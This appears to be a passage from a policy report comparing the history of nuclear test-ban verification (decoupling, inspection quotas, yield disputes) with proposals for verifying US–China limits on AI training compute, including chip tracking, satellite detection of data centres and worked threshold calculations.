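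According to SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from a Stockholm peace research institute, there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and governments have to negotiate one for each treaty. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, lists assumptions that affect the answer, including the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the chance of an effective response.

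A simple calculation shows how these assumptions can outweigh an improvement in detection. Suppose that a secret test would gain a government G if nobody discovered it and cost it C if somebody did, and that p is the chance of discovery. Cheating pays on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pC, so monitoring should deter it when

p > G / (G + C)

An official who thinks the loss from discovery would be nine times the gain from the test needs at least a 10 percent chance of detection, while one who thinks they are about equal needs at least 50 percent. If better seismometers raise the chance from 20 to 40 percent, neither official has a reason to change position. A rise to 60 percent should satisfy both, so measurements still matter. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reads Gallagher in much this way, as saying that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable standards and political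 leaders choose within it.

That choice came to look scientific partly because, as Richards and Zavales point out, officials asked scientists to judge what was acceptable as well as what was technically possible. Hans Bethe's 1958 panel judged the political benefits of a ban, although it had no diplomats or political scientists.

Opponents of a ban also went beyond their technical expertise. C. Paul Robinson directed Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, and had earlier led the American team that negotiated the verification protocols to the 1974 treaty. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), he told senators that only they could decide whether the risks of a ban were acceptable, but he also advised them not to accept limits that other countries might observe less strictly than the United States. He was entitled to that opinion,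 but it depended on his view of Russian and Chinese intentions as well as on his knowledge of weapons.

New evidence may not change minds even when scientists keep to technical questions. According to SIPRI, states and individuals tend to use evidence to support the attitudes they already have. Barth's study of the 1959 talks, however, found that scientists' nationality predicted how they read the data, but the American scientists' private opinions of a ban did not.

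Richards and Zavales find that seismologists made their greatest advances after 1963, by monitoring underground tests. The negotiators of 1958 to 1963 therefore had to set a standard before anyone could gather most of the evidence they needed. By the time that evidence existed, both superpowers had large underground testing programmes that their weapons laboratories wanted to continue.

### The sceptics' case

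Edward Teller compared a secret nuclear tester to a bootlegger. According to TIME's *Beware the Atomic Bootlegger*, he was answering people who thought a test ban would police itself because the whole world would notice a nuclear explosion. Teller replied that a test is easy to notice only if the tester uses the most obvious method. A cheater needs only one weakness in the detection network. New stations remove some weaknesses, but a cheater who knows where the stations are can look for others.

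The sceptics add that a ban constrains an open society more than a closed one. Richards and Zavales report that during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, American officials did not even let the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories buy cable, because the purchase might have suggested that the United States was about to resume testing. The Soviet Union then began a huge series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time. A panel under Bethe, who supported a ban and so had no reason to exaggerate, concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause.

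The United States also has trouble staying prepared to test. In 1963 the government promised to keep the ability to resume atmospheric testing, but Robinson testified that the budget for this fell by about half each year once the treaty was in force.

Better seismometers would not have corrected this imbalance, because the Soviet Union gained its advantage by preparing in secret and then testing openly. The episode is poor evidence that it would have carried out hidden tests, but it does support the view that a closed society can use a period of restraint differently from an open one. *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange on arms control verification, includes the conservative conclusion that Americans can take their own compliance for granted, so they need to be very sure of the other side's.

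The sceptics also need to show that tests small enough to hide are worth carrying out. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the proposed system could detect explosions as small as 1.5–3 kt in tuff and 10–20 kt in loose alluvium. It thought Soviet designers could study most of the important principles of nuclear weapons with tests below those limits.

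By 1999 the dispute had moved to much smaller yields. Robinson believed that tests below a kiloton could help with certain designs, and doubted that monitors would ever detect the smallest ones reliably. He warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. He expected little from on-site inspections, because a guilty government would probably keep inspectors out by citing its sovereignty or saying the site was dangerous.

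Schneider, a former Pentagon arms control official, argues in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (2025) that Russia and China have already carried out such tests. He quotes the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 judgement that Russia could develop a 10-ton weapon using only tests with yields measured in kilograms. He also cites the State Department's 2020 finding that Russia had conducted weapons experiments with a nuclear yield. In November 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the Central Intelligence Agency had confirmed to him that both countries had broken the American zero-yield standard.

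Outsiders cannot check these findings, because the intelligence behind them is secret. The State Department acknowledged in 2020 that it did not know how many self-sustaining nuclear experiments Russia had conducted the year before, "if any". Schneider also cites Russian press reports of a new warhead that gives more explosive power for its weight, and argues that Russia could not have trusted such a design without testing it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Russia could have made the improvement without tests. Schneider believes a country could hide tests of 1 to 10 kt by decoupling, but the National Research Council's seismologists had judged this not credible for countries of concern.

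Robinson's testimony suggests that small secret tests would be most useful to countries such as Russia and China, which already have tested designs to maintain or adapt. The sceptics' concern about those countries is therefore reasonable. Robinson pointed out that South Africa and other countries had built credible weapons without testing, so a new nuclear state may not need to test at all. He also doubted that any country could develop a powerful and varied arsenal without full development tests, which would be harder to hide.

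### A test for shifting goalposts

A government shifts the goalposts when it raises its standard of adequacy after monitors have met the earlier one, without new evidence that calls for the change. Motives are a poor guide to whether this has happened, because an official who wants to keep testing may still point out a real gap. It is easier to check what the objectors did:

- Did new evidence prompt the objection?
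- Did the objection come after monitors had met the earlier demand?
- Did the objector say what would satisfy it?
- Did the objection shrink as data came in?

The answers need to be considered together. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records Teller's reminder that he had warned in July 1958 that the American delegation misjudged how well underground tests could be detected. The Hardtack II explosions three months later gave some support to his doubt. An objection can therefore be sound even if no new evidence prompted it. Answering the second question also requires checking who is objecting. If one critic accepts a 5 kt threshold and another later demands 1 kt, neither has necessarily changed position.

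| Episode | New evidence? | After the earlier demand was met? | Remedy stated? | Shrank with data? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1959 data | Yes, from Hardtack II | No | Partly: more stations, later a magnitude limit | Yes, as earthquake counts fell | Sound doubt, overstated |
| Decoupling | Yes, a new theory that experiments later supported | Not when scientists first raised it | Seldom | Partly: measured factors fell, but some critics ignored them | Sound doubt, which some critics exaggerated |
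| US inspection quotas | Yes, in part | No | Yes, a number of visits | Yes, from 20 a year to 7 | Bargaining within a falling demand |
| Soviet yields | No, for the tighter accuracy standard | Yes | Yes, CORRTEX | Only slightly, in 1990 | Shifted goalposts |
| Tests below one kiloton | Partly: studies of their military value | Partly: monitoring was approaching 1 kt, but the treaty set zero | By Robinson, yes | Little | Sound doubt about detection; military value disputed |

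The dispute over Soviet yields comes closest to a clear case of shifting goalposts. Washington had accepted a factor of two, and it had no good technical reason to insist on 1.3. It also did little to gather evidence that might have answered its objection. In June 1988 the Reagan administration was still complaining that seismologists had too little data, but it turned down a practical way to collect more. It told a House committee that comparing CORRTEX with seismic stations on Soviet soil would "serve no practical purpose".

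Robinson gives a more favourable account of the same dispute. He says the 1974 treaty went unratified for so long because the United States lacked reliable means of verification, which the new protocols supplied. The administration did name a remedy that the Soviet Union could accept, and when the Soviet Union agreed to on-site measurement, the administration supported ratification and raised no new objection. But the remedy also suited officials who wanted to keep testing.

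Decoupling is harder to judge because its supporters and critics were often answering different questions. Latter and Bethe were right that a cavity could muffle an explosion, but that did not show that a state could secretly build one large enough for a useful test. The United States had trouble building one openly. In 1962 engineers on Project Dribble expected a cavity for a 100-ton explosion to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how difficult decoupling is, though funding problems had also interrupted the work. Critics were right to keep warning about small cavities in salt, but those who applied the best decoupling factor from a small test to a 70 kt explosion were ignoring the data.

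Ellis (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*, reports that for tests below a kiloton, Robinson asked the Senate for an international standard based on detectability instead of "an unverifiable zero". Every country could then carry out experiments too small for others to detect, so honest countries would not have to forgo tests that cheaters could run in secret.

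Robinson's proposal has drawbacks. The smallest detectable explosion varies from region to region and falls as networks improve, so governments would have to keep revising the limit or accept an outdated one. They could also argue about whether a test had slightly exceeded it, as Washington and Moscow did over the 150 kt limit. But he gave supporters of a ban something to negotiate, which a critic who says only that some test might escape detection does not, because that will be true of every network.

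### Evidence against a simple story of bad faith

Several people acted in ways that are hard to explain by bad faith. Bethe wanted a test ban, but he defended the decoupling theory, which did the most to damage the case for one. American negotiators reduced the number of inspections they demanded as Project Vela lowered estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes. They also considered what the Senate would accept, but a government determined to prevent agreement could have kept asking for 20 inspections.

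Supporters of a total ban also delayed the 1974 treaty. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Carter administration feared that if it asked the Senate to ratify the 150 kt limit, opponents would attach conditions that made a total ban impossible. The delay made political sense, but it also put off the exchange of data on Soviet explosions. When the Senate voted in 1990, senators who disagreed about a total ban could all support the treaty, because it allowed the United States to keep testing.

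The Soviet Union did not follow the evidence consistently either. In 1959 its negotiators refused for months to consider data that made detection look harder, and held to an old standard that the data had called into question. In the 1980s Moscow accepted the CORRTEX method, although it could not help verify the total test ban Moscow said it wanted. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that negotiators did not want to offend Washington while seeking agreements on other weapons. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists also welcomed the distraction, because they too faced growing pressure at home to stop testing.

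In 1995 President Clinton, who supported a ban, widened the gap between what the treaty would forbid and what monitors could detect by choosing a zero-yield standard. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* describes this choice as an attempt to move the negotiations forward. Robinson recalls that the White House asked the directors of the weapons laboratories what it would take to get them "on-board". The directors obtained six safeguards, including a presidential promise to withdraw from the treaty if they could no longer vouch for a critical weapon without testing it. Other safeguards provided for research on monitoring and better intelligence, but no foreseeable seismic network could detect the smallest experiments that the treaty forbids.

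## What the precedent suggests for verifying limits on AI

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement limiting how either trains AI systems, so neither has had to say what evidence of compliance it would accept. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Researchers are already studying how to verify stricter limits, and many look to nuclear arms control for lessons.

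### What states would have to verify

Most proposals focus on training, when a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to build its abilities. The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons for monitoring this computing power instead of data or algorithms, including that developers cannot build advanced AI without it and that the equipment is bulky enough to find.

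One possible rule would require each state to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and to let the other side monitor it. Daley's test case is such a rule between the United States and China. The rule would give each side warning of what the other was building but would not stop either from building it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Monitors must confirm that declared computing produced the models the state says it did, and that those models have the required properties, such as having passed a safety test. They must also check that known data centres are not doing unreported work, and that nobody has hidden enough chips elsewhere to break the agreement.

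A monitoring device attached to an AI chip gives no information about undeclared chips, just as the CORRTEX cable could not detect a secret explosion.

### What is ready and what still needs research

Baker and his colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, describe six "layers" of verification, any one of which might eventually be enough to verify compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe many of the same methods and roughly estimate how long each would take to develop.

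| Method | How ready it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Usable at once, according to Scher and Thiergart | States must admit foreign inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable with little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues | Nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state |
| Security features inside chips | Need more research | Chips may have hidden flaws, and states may have to replace insecure ones |
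| Devices that intercept data between chips | Need more research, but could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors, with checks on samples of declared work | Need more research, but could fit existing data centres | Both sides need computers they trust for the checking |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic and says states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both estimates depend on governments investing heavily and letting inspectors in, so they differ less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably get around the technical layers of verification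 until researchers make substantial progress.

Two later reviews also find that the simplest methods are the closest to being usable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear programmes are not producing weapons. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, but gives a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand one.

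These ratings are all expert judgements. Baker and colleagues based theirs on published research, their own analysis and 18 interviews, and they say that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. The layers may also be less independent than they hope. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each independently had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But a state that keeps tight control over its scientists would weaken all three at once, just as a state with long testing experience could overcome several of the obstacles to decoupling.

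### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that the difficulties of verification make one another worse. He starts with access. To check a declared training run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show a rival how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

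Some technologies are easier than others to monitor without exposing secrets. Drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley contrasts missile silos, which satellites can count, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is nearly as visible as a silo, but what happens inside is as hard to interpret as the contents of a fermenter.

Better analysis can let inspectors learn more from less data, but it also helps spies. Someone who combined routine reports of chip use with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records might work out a laboratory's development schedule. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data that its rival has stored. It therefore shares less, and its rival becomes less certain that it is complying.

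Domestic officials and legislators whose consent a government needs can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the original fear of espionage.

The nuclear record supports the first and last parts of this argument. Soviet leaders cited the risk of spies when they withdrew their offer of inspections, and in the 1980s Washington tightened its accuracy requirement for measuring Soviet tests. The record gives less support to the claim about analysis, because seismic recordings reveal little except earthquakes and explosions, and better seismology reduced the need for foreign stations and inspectors. Daley's concern about analysis rests on the nature of computing data, and nobody has measured how much a rival could learn from the reports a treaty would require.

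Demands for verification can also stop rising. When the Soviet Union accepted on-site measurement, the United States ratified the 150 kt limit and did not raise its demands again.

#### Daley's proposals

Daley wants governments to design monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be technically separated from other secrets and the inspected state can check what monitors collected and kept. He acknowledges that this may not be possible against a rival state.

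He also proposes a procedure for testing doubts. Before a test, the parties would agree on a threat model, a description of what a cheater could do and with what resources. The testers would disclose their funding, independent teams would repeat the work, and everyone would publish the uncertainty in their results. A panel that all parties trust could handle sensitive cases, keeping the methods secret but releasing the conclusions. Governments would have to base new demands for access on tested evidence.

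Finally, Daley wants joint tests before negotiating positions harden. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested the seismic network for two decades before the comprehensive test ban treaty. AI develops too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially.

Such a procedure would have helped in some of the nuclear disputes. If senators in 1999 had had an agreed estimate of how much decoupling could muffle tests of different yields, Trent Lott could hardly have claimed that a 70 kt test could pass for 1 kt. But a government can ignore good evidence, as the Reagan administration did in 1988 when it dismissed the Office of Technology Assessment's findings on seismic accuracy without giving technical reasons. Governments would therefore have to commit in advance to responding to the results of joint tests.

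### Pilot projects in 2026

Some of this testing has begun, mostly outside government. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. Devices would record data on the network, and computers would later repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Because rival states may never trust the same chip, each would run the checks on its own computers, and they would then compare answers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for this kind of repeated computation.

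Another experiment concerned secrecy. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how both parties to an agreement could examine the code that checks compliance. Programmers can write this code to keep only the result of the check, whereas a human inspector may also remember unrelated information.

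Other researchers have suggested ways to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips are and who uses them, which would help enforce American export rules and would also test methods for later treaties. IFP, an American policy institute, wants a consortium of industry and government to build a fully verifiable data centre.

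These projects are useful, but most involve friendly participants. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 mattered because American and Soviet specialists each measured an explosion on the other's territory. The closest AI counterpart so far is a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), which American, Chinese and other researchers published in November 2026. It discusses how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims they can check, and how they could develop the tools together.

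### Three doubts about a computing threshold

A sceptic could object that a state might train a model at an undeclared site, spread the training over many places, or use more efficient methods to stay below the threshold. The evidence for these objections differs.

#### Undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In the available sample, it recognised every site using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, but missed all four smaller sites. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings.

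Records of sales and ownership provide another check. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

These figures describe sites that nobody was known to be hiding, much as the Geneva experts' figures described natural earthquakes. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. The figures therefore partly measure the risk from small, unconcealed sites, but whether a state could hide a large one is untested.

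#### Training in several places

Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Developers can already train a model on separate groups of computers that exchange data only occasionally. The idea that a state could do this secretly for one of the largest runs is a hypothesis, much as decoupling was in 1959, when the physics was sound but nobody knew whether it would work at a useful scale.

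The best response may be to track chips instead of buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If monitors register each new chip as it leaves the factory, they can count it wherever it goes. Registration would miss chips sold before the agreement, so monitors would depend heavily on the first declarations to count those.

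#### Efficiency gains

The third objection is that a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the systems it was written for, because developers find better methods and need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Daley adds that some models become more capable when they use more computing time on each answer, with no new training run.

Nuclear monitoring had no close equivalent to the efficiency gains that let developers train equally capable AI with less computing. A kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1996 as in 1958, and the smallest explosion that seismologists could detect kept falling. With AI, negotiators may have to keep lowering the computing threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as they do, the search for hidden sites will fail first. A government that asked for a lower threshold because of efficiency gains would not be changing its demands unfairly,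 provided it had measured those gains.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Mauricio Baker wrote before leading the RAND survey, is the most detailed early comparison. Baker concluded with "qualified optimism". The strongest monitoring systems for nuclear materials, missiles and tests had no known major failures, and he thought that suitable preparation could reduce the main problems of AI verification to ones that states had managed before. States would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable cost, and a limited first system that they could easily strengthen.

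Baker's evidence for starting small is good. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The record of success he cites is less conclusive, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems. It also shows only whether monitors missed cheating, not whether governments accepted the monitoring. The International Monitoring System has done well by Baker's measure, detecting all six of North Korea's declared tests, yet the treaty it serves has not entered into force.

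Early data are thin in both cases. The Geneva experts relied mainly on the Rainier test, and the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. Large training runs, like nuclear tests, have a physical footprint, and advanced chips come from far fewer suppliers than uranium does. Joint experiments are also possible for AI, and in one respect they are easier. A test ban forbids setting off a decoupled nuclear explosion to see whether monitors notice, but governments could lawfully stage a mock violation of an AI agreement, using a harmless model and chips that one team hides from another. They need not wait decades for evidence, though they currently have nothing like the seismologists' archive of more than 1,500 underground explosions.

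Other differences make AI harder to monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it changes during negotiations. The paper also argues that nuclear inspectors could compare physical measurements with objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to treaties that limit AI capabilities, but a weaker one to limits on computing, since monitors can count chips and measure electricity.

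Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compared inspection arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties and found practical obstacles to inspecting AI. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could therefore struggle to keep staff who understand the systems they inspect.

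The most serious difference may be that one secret training run could produce a finished model, which its owners could then copy. Daley notes that discovery after that point provides information but no warning. Weapon designers, by contrast, often need a series of tests, and each one gives monitors another chance to detect a violation.

### Why the sceptics may be right

Baker's case study shows that doubts about verification can be justified, though the history of the test ban might tempt supporters of an AI agreement to treat every doubt as an excuse. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared, and they failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had assumed, among other things, that national intelligence agencies would find such places. Iraq came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings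 next to ones that inspectors visited, and the discovery in 1991 led the IAEA to seek much wider powers.

The IAEA's inspections could not find undeclared sites. Research on AI verification has a similar imbalance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, explicitly excludes undeclared computing. That is reasonable for one engineering project, but a treaty that relied only on such tools would repeat the IAEA's mistake.

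Sceptics may also be right that high stakes could make cheating harder to deter. If a state expected to gain nine times as much from a secret training run as it would lose if caught, monitors would need more than a 90 percent chance of catching it to deter it. A state that expected a lasting lead over its rivals might take the risk even if it was more likely than that to be caught. Daley concedes that the country in front might then have no reason to join an agreement, however good the monitoring.

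### A worked example of an agreed standard

If two states agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, they should write down what would count as adequate verification before arguing about whether they can achieve it.

Negotiators of a limit on AI training would first have to define a violation by specifying which chips count, how to add up computation done at several sites, and whether further training of an existing model belongs to the same run. Otherwise, each side could accuse the other based on its own calculations, as the Geneva delegations did when they used different magnitude scales.

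The threshold largely determines how hard monitoring will be. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If developers achieve 40 percent of that rate, a 100-day training run would need roughly the following equipment. The last column shows how many of the four proposals with thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would impose an outright ban.

| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed | Power | Proposals that ban larger runs |
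|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 1 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | None |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | 2 |

A single site that performed 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would draw well over 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites have reliably detected such sites. A site that performed 10²⁴ operations in the same time would draw far less than that. Supporters and critics of "a computing threshold" may therefore disagree only because they have different thresholds in mind.

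The states would next set a probability and a deadline. They might require a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run within 60 days of its start, which would leave 40 days to respond. If monitors had a 50 percent chance of detecting the run in each 30-day period, they would have only a 75 percent chance by day 60. To reach 90 percent, they would need a 68 percent chance in each period. The states must also specify in the standard the threat model behind these numbers, including how much effort the cheater puts into concealment, and the mock violations they will use to test the numbers.

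For declared data centres, a standard expressed as a percentage could be misleading. If checkers repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces of work and find no discrepancy, they can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the total is false. But if a country has a million H100s, 1 percent of their work over a year comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to break the rule. If checkers repeated 3,000 pieces and still found no discrepancy, the upper bound on false work would be a tenth as large. The standard should therefore be expressed in operations, as the size of the largest hidden run that monitors may miss.

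False alarms need a limit too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If monitors wrongly suspected one in a hundred each year, they would have to investigate 3 to 13 sites at the higher threshold, but 100 to 300 at the lower one. In 1959, estimates of hundreds of ambiguous earthquakes a year made a test ban look hopeless. The two states should agree on what evidence justifies a visit, what inspectors may see and keep, and how quickly they must be admitted. Under the comprehensive test ban, an inspection may last 130 days, which is longer than the training run in this example.

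Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a powerful state or its allies. The parties would also have to agree on the consequences of a confirmed violation. Daley suggests consequences that escalate, such as closer inspection followed by the loss of access to the other side's market.

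The standard would need a procedure for changing it. Suppose better methods each year halve the computing needed for a given ability. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A 100-day training run would then need around 3,600 H100s and less than 4 megawatts, which satellites might miss. The parties could agree to measure efficiency every six months with a fixed set of tests, and to lower the threshold when the results passed a stated level. They would also have to improve the monitoring at the same time, or admit that the lower threshold was harder to verify.

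A government could ask for a stricter standard at other times if it had new evidence, such as a mock violation that monitors missed. It would have to name the remedy it wanted and submit the claim to a joint test. If it had only thought of a new way to cheat, it could ask for that test but could not suspend the agreement while waiting for the result.
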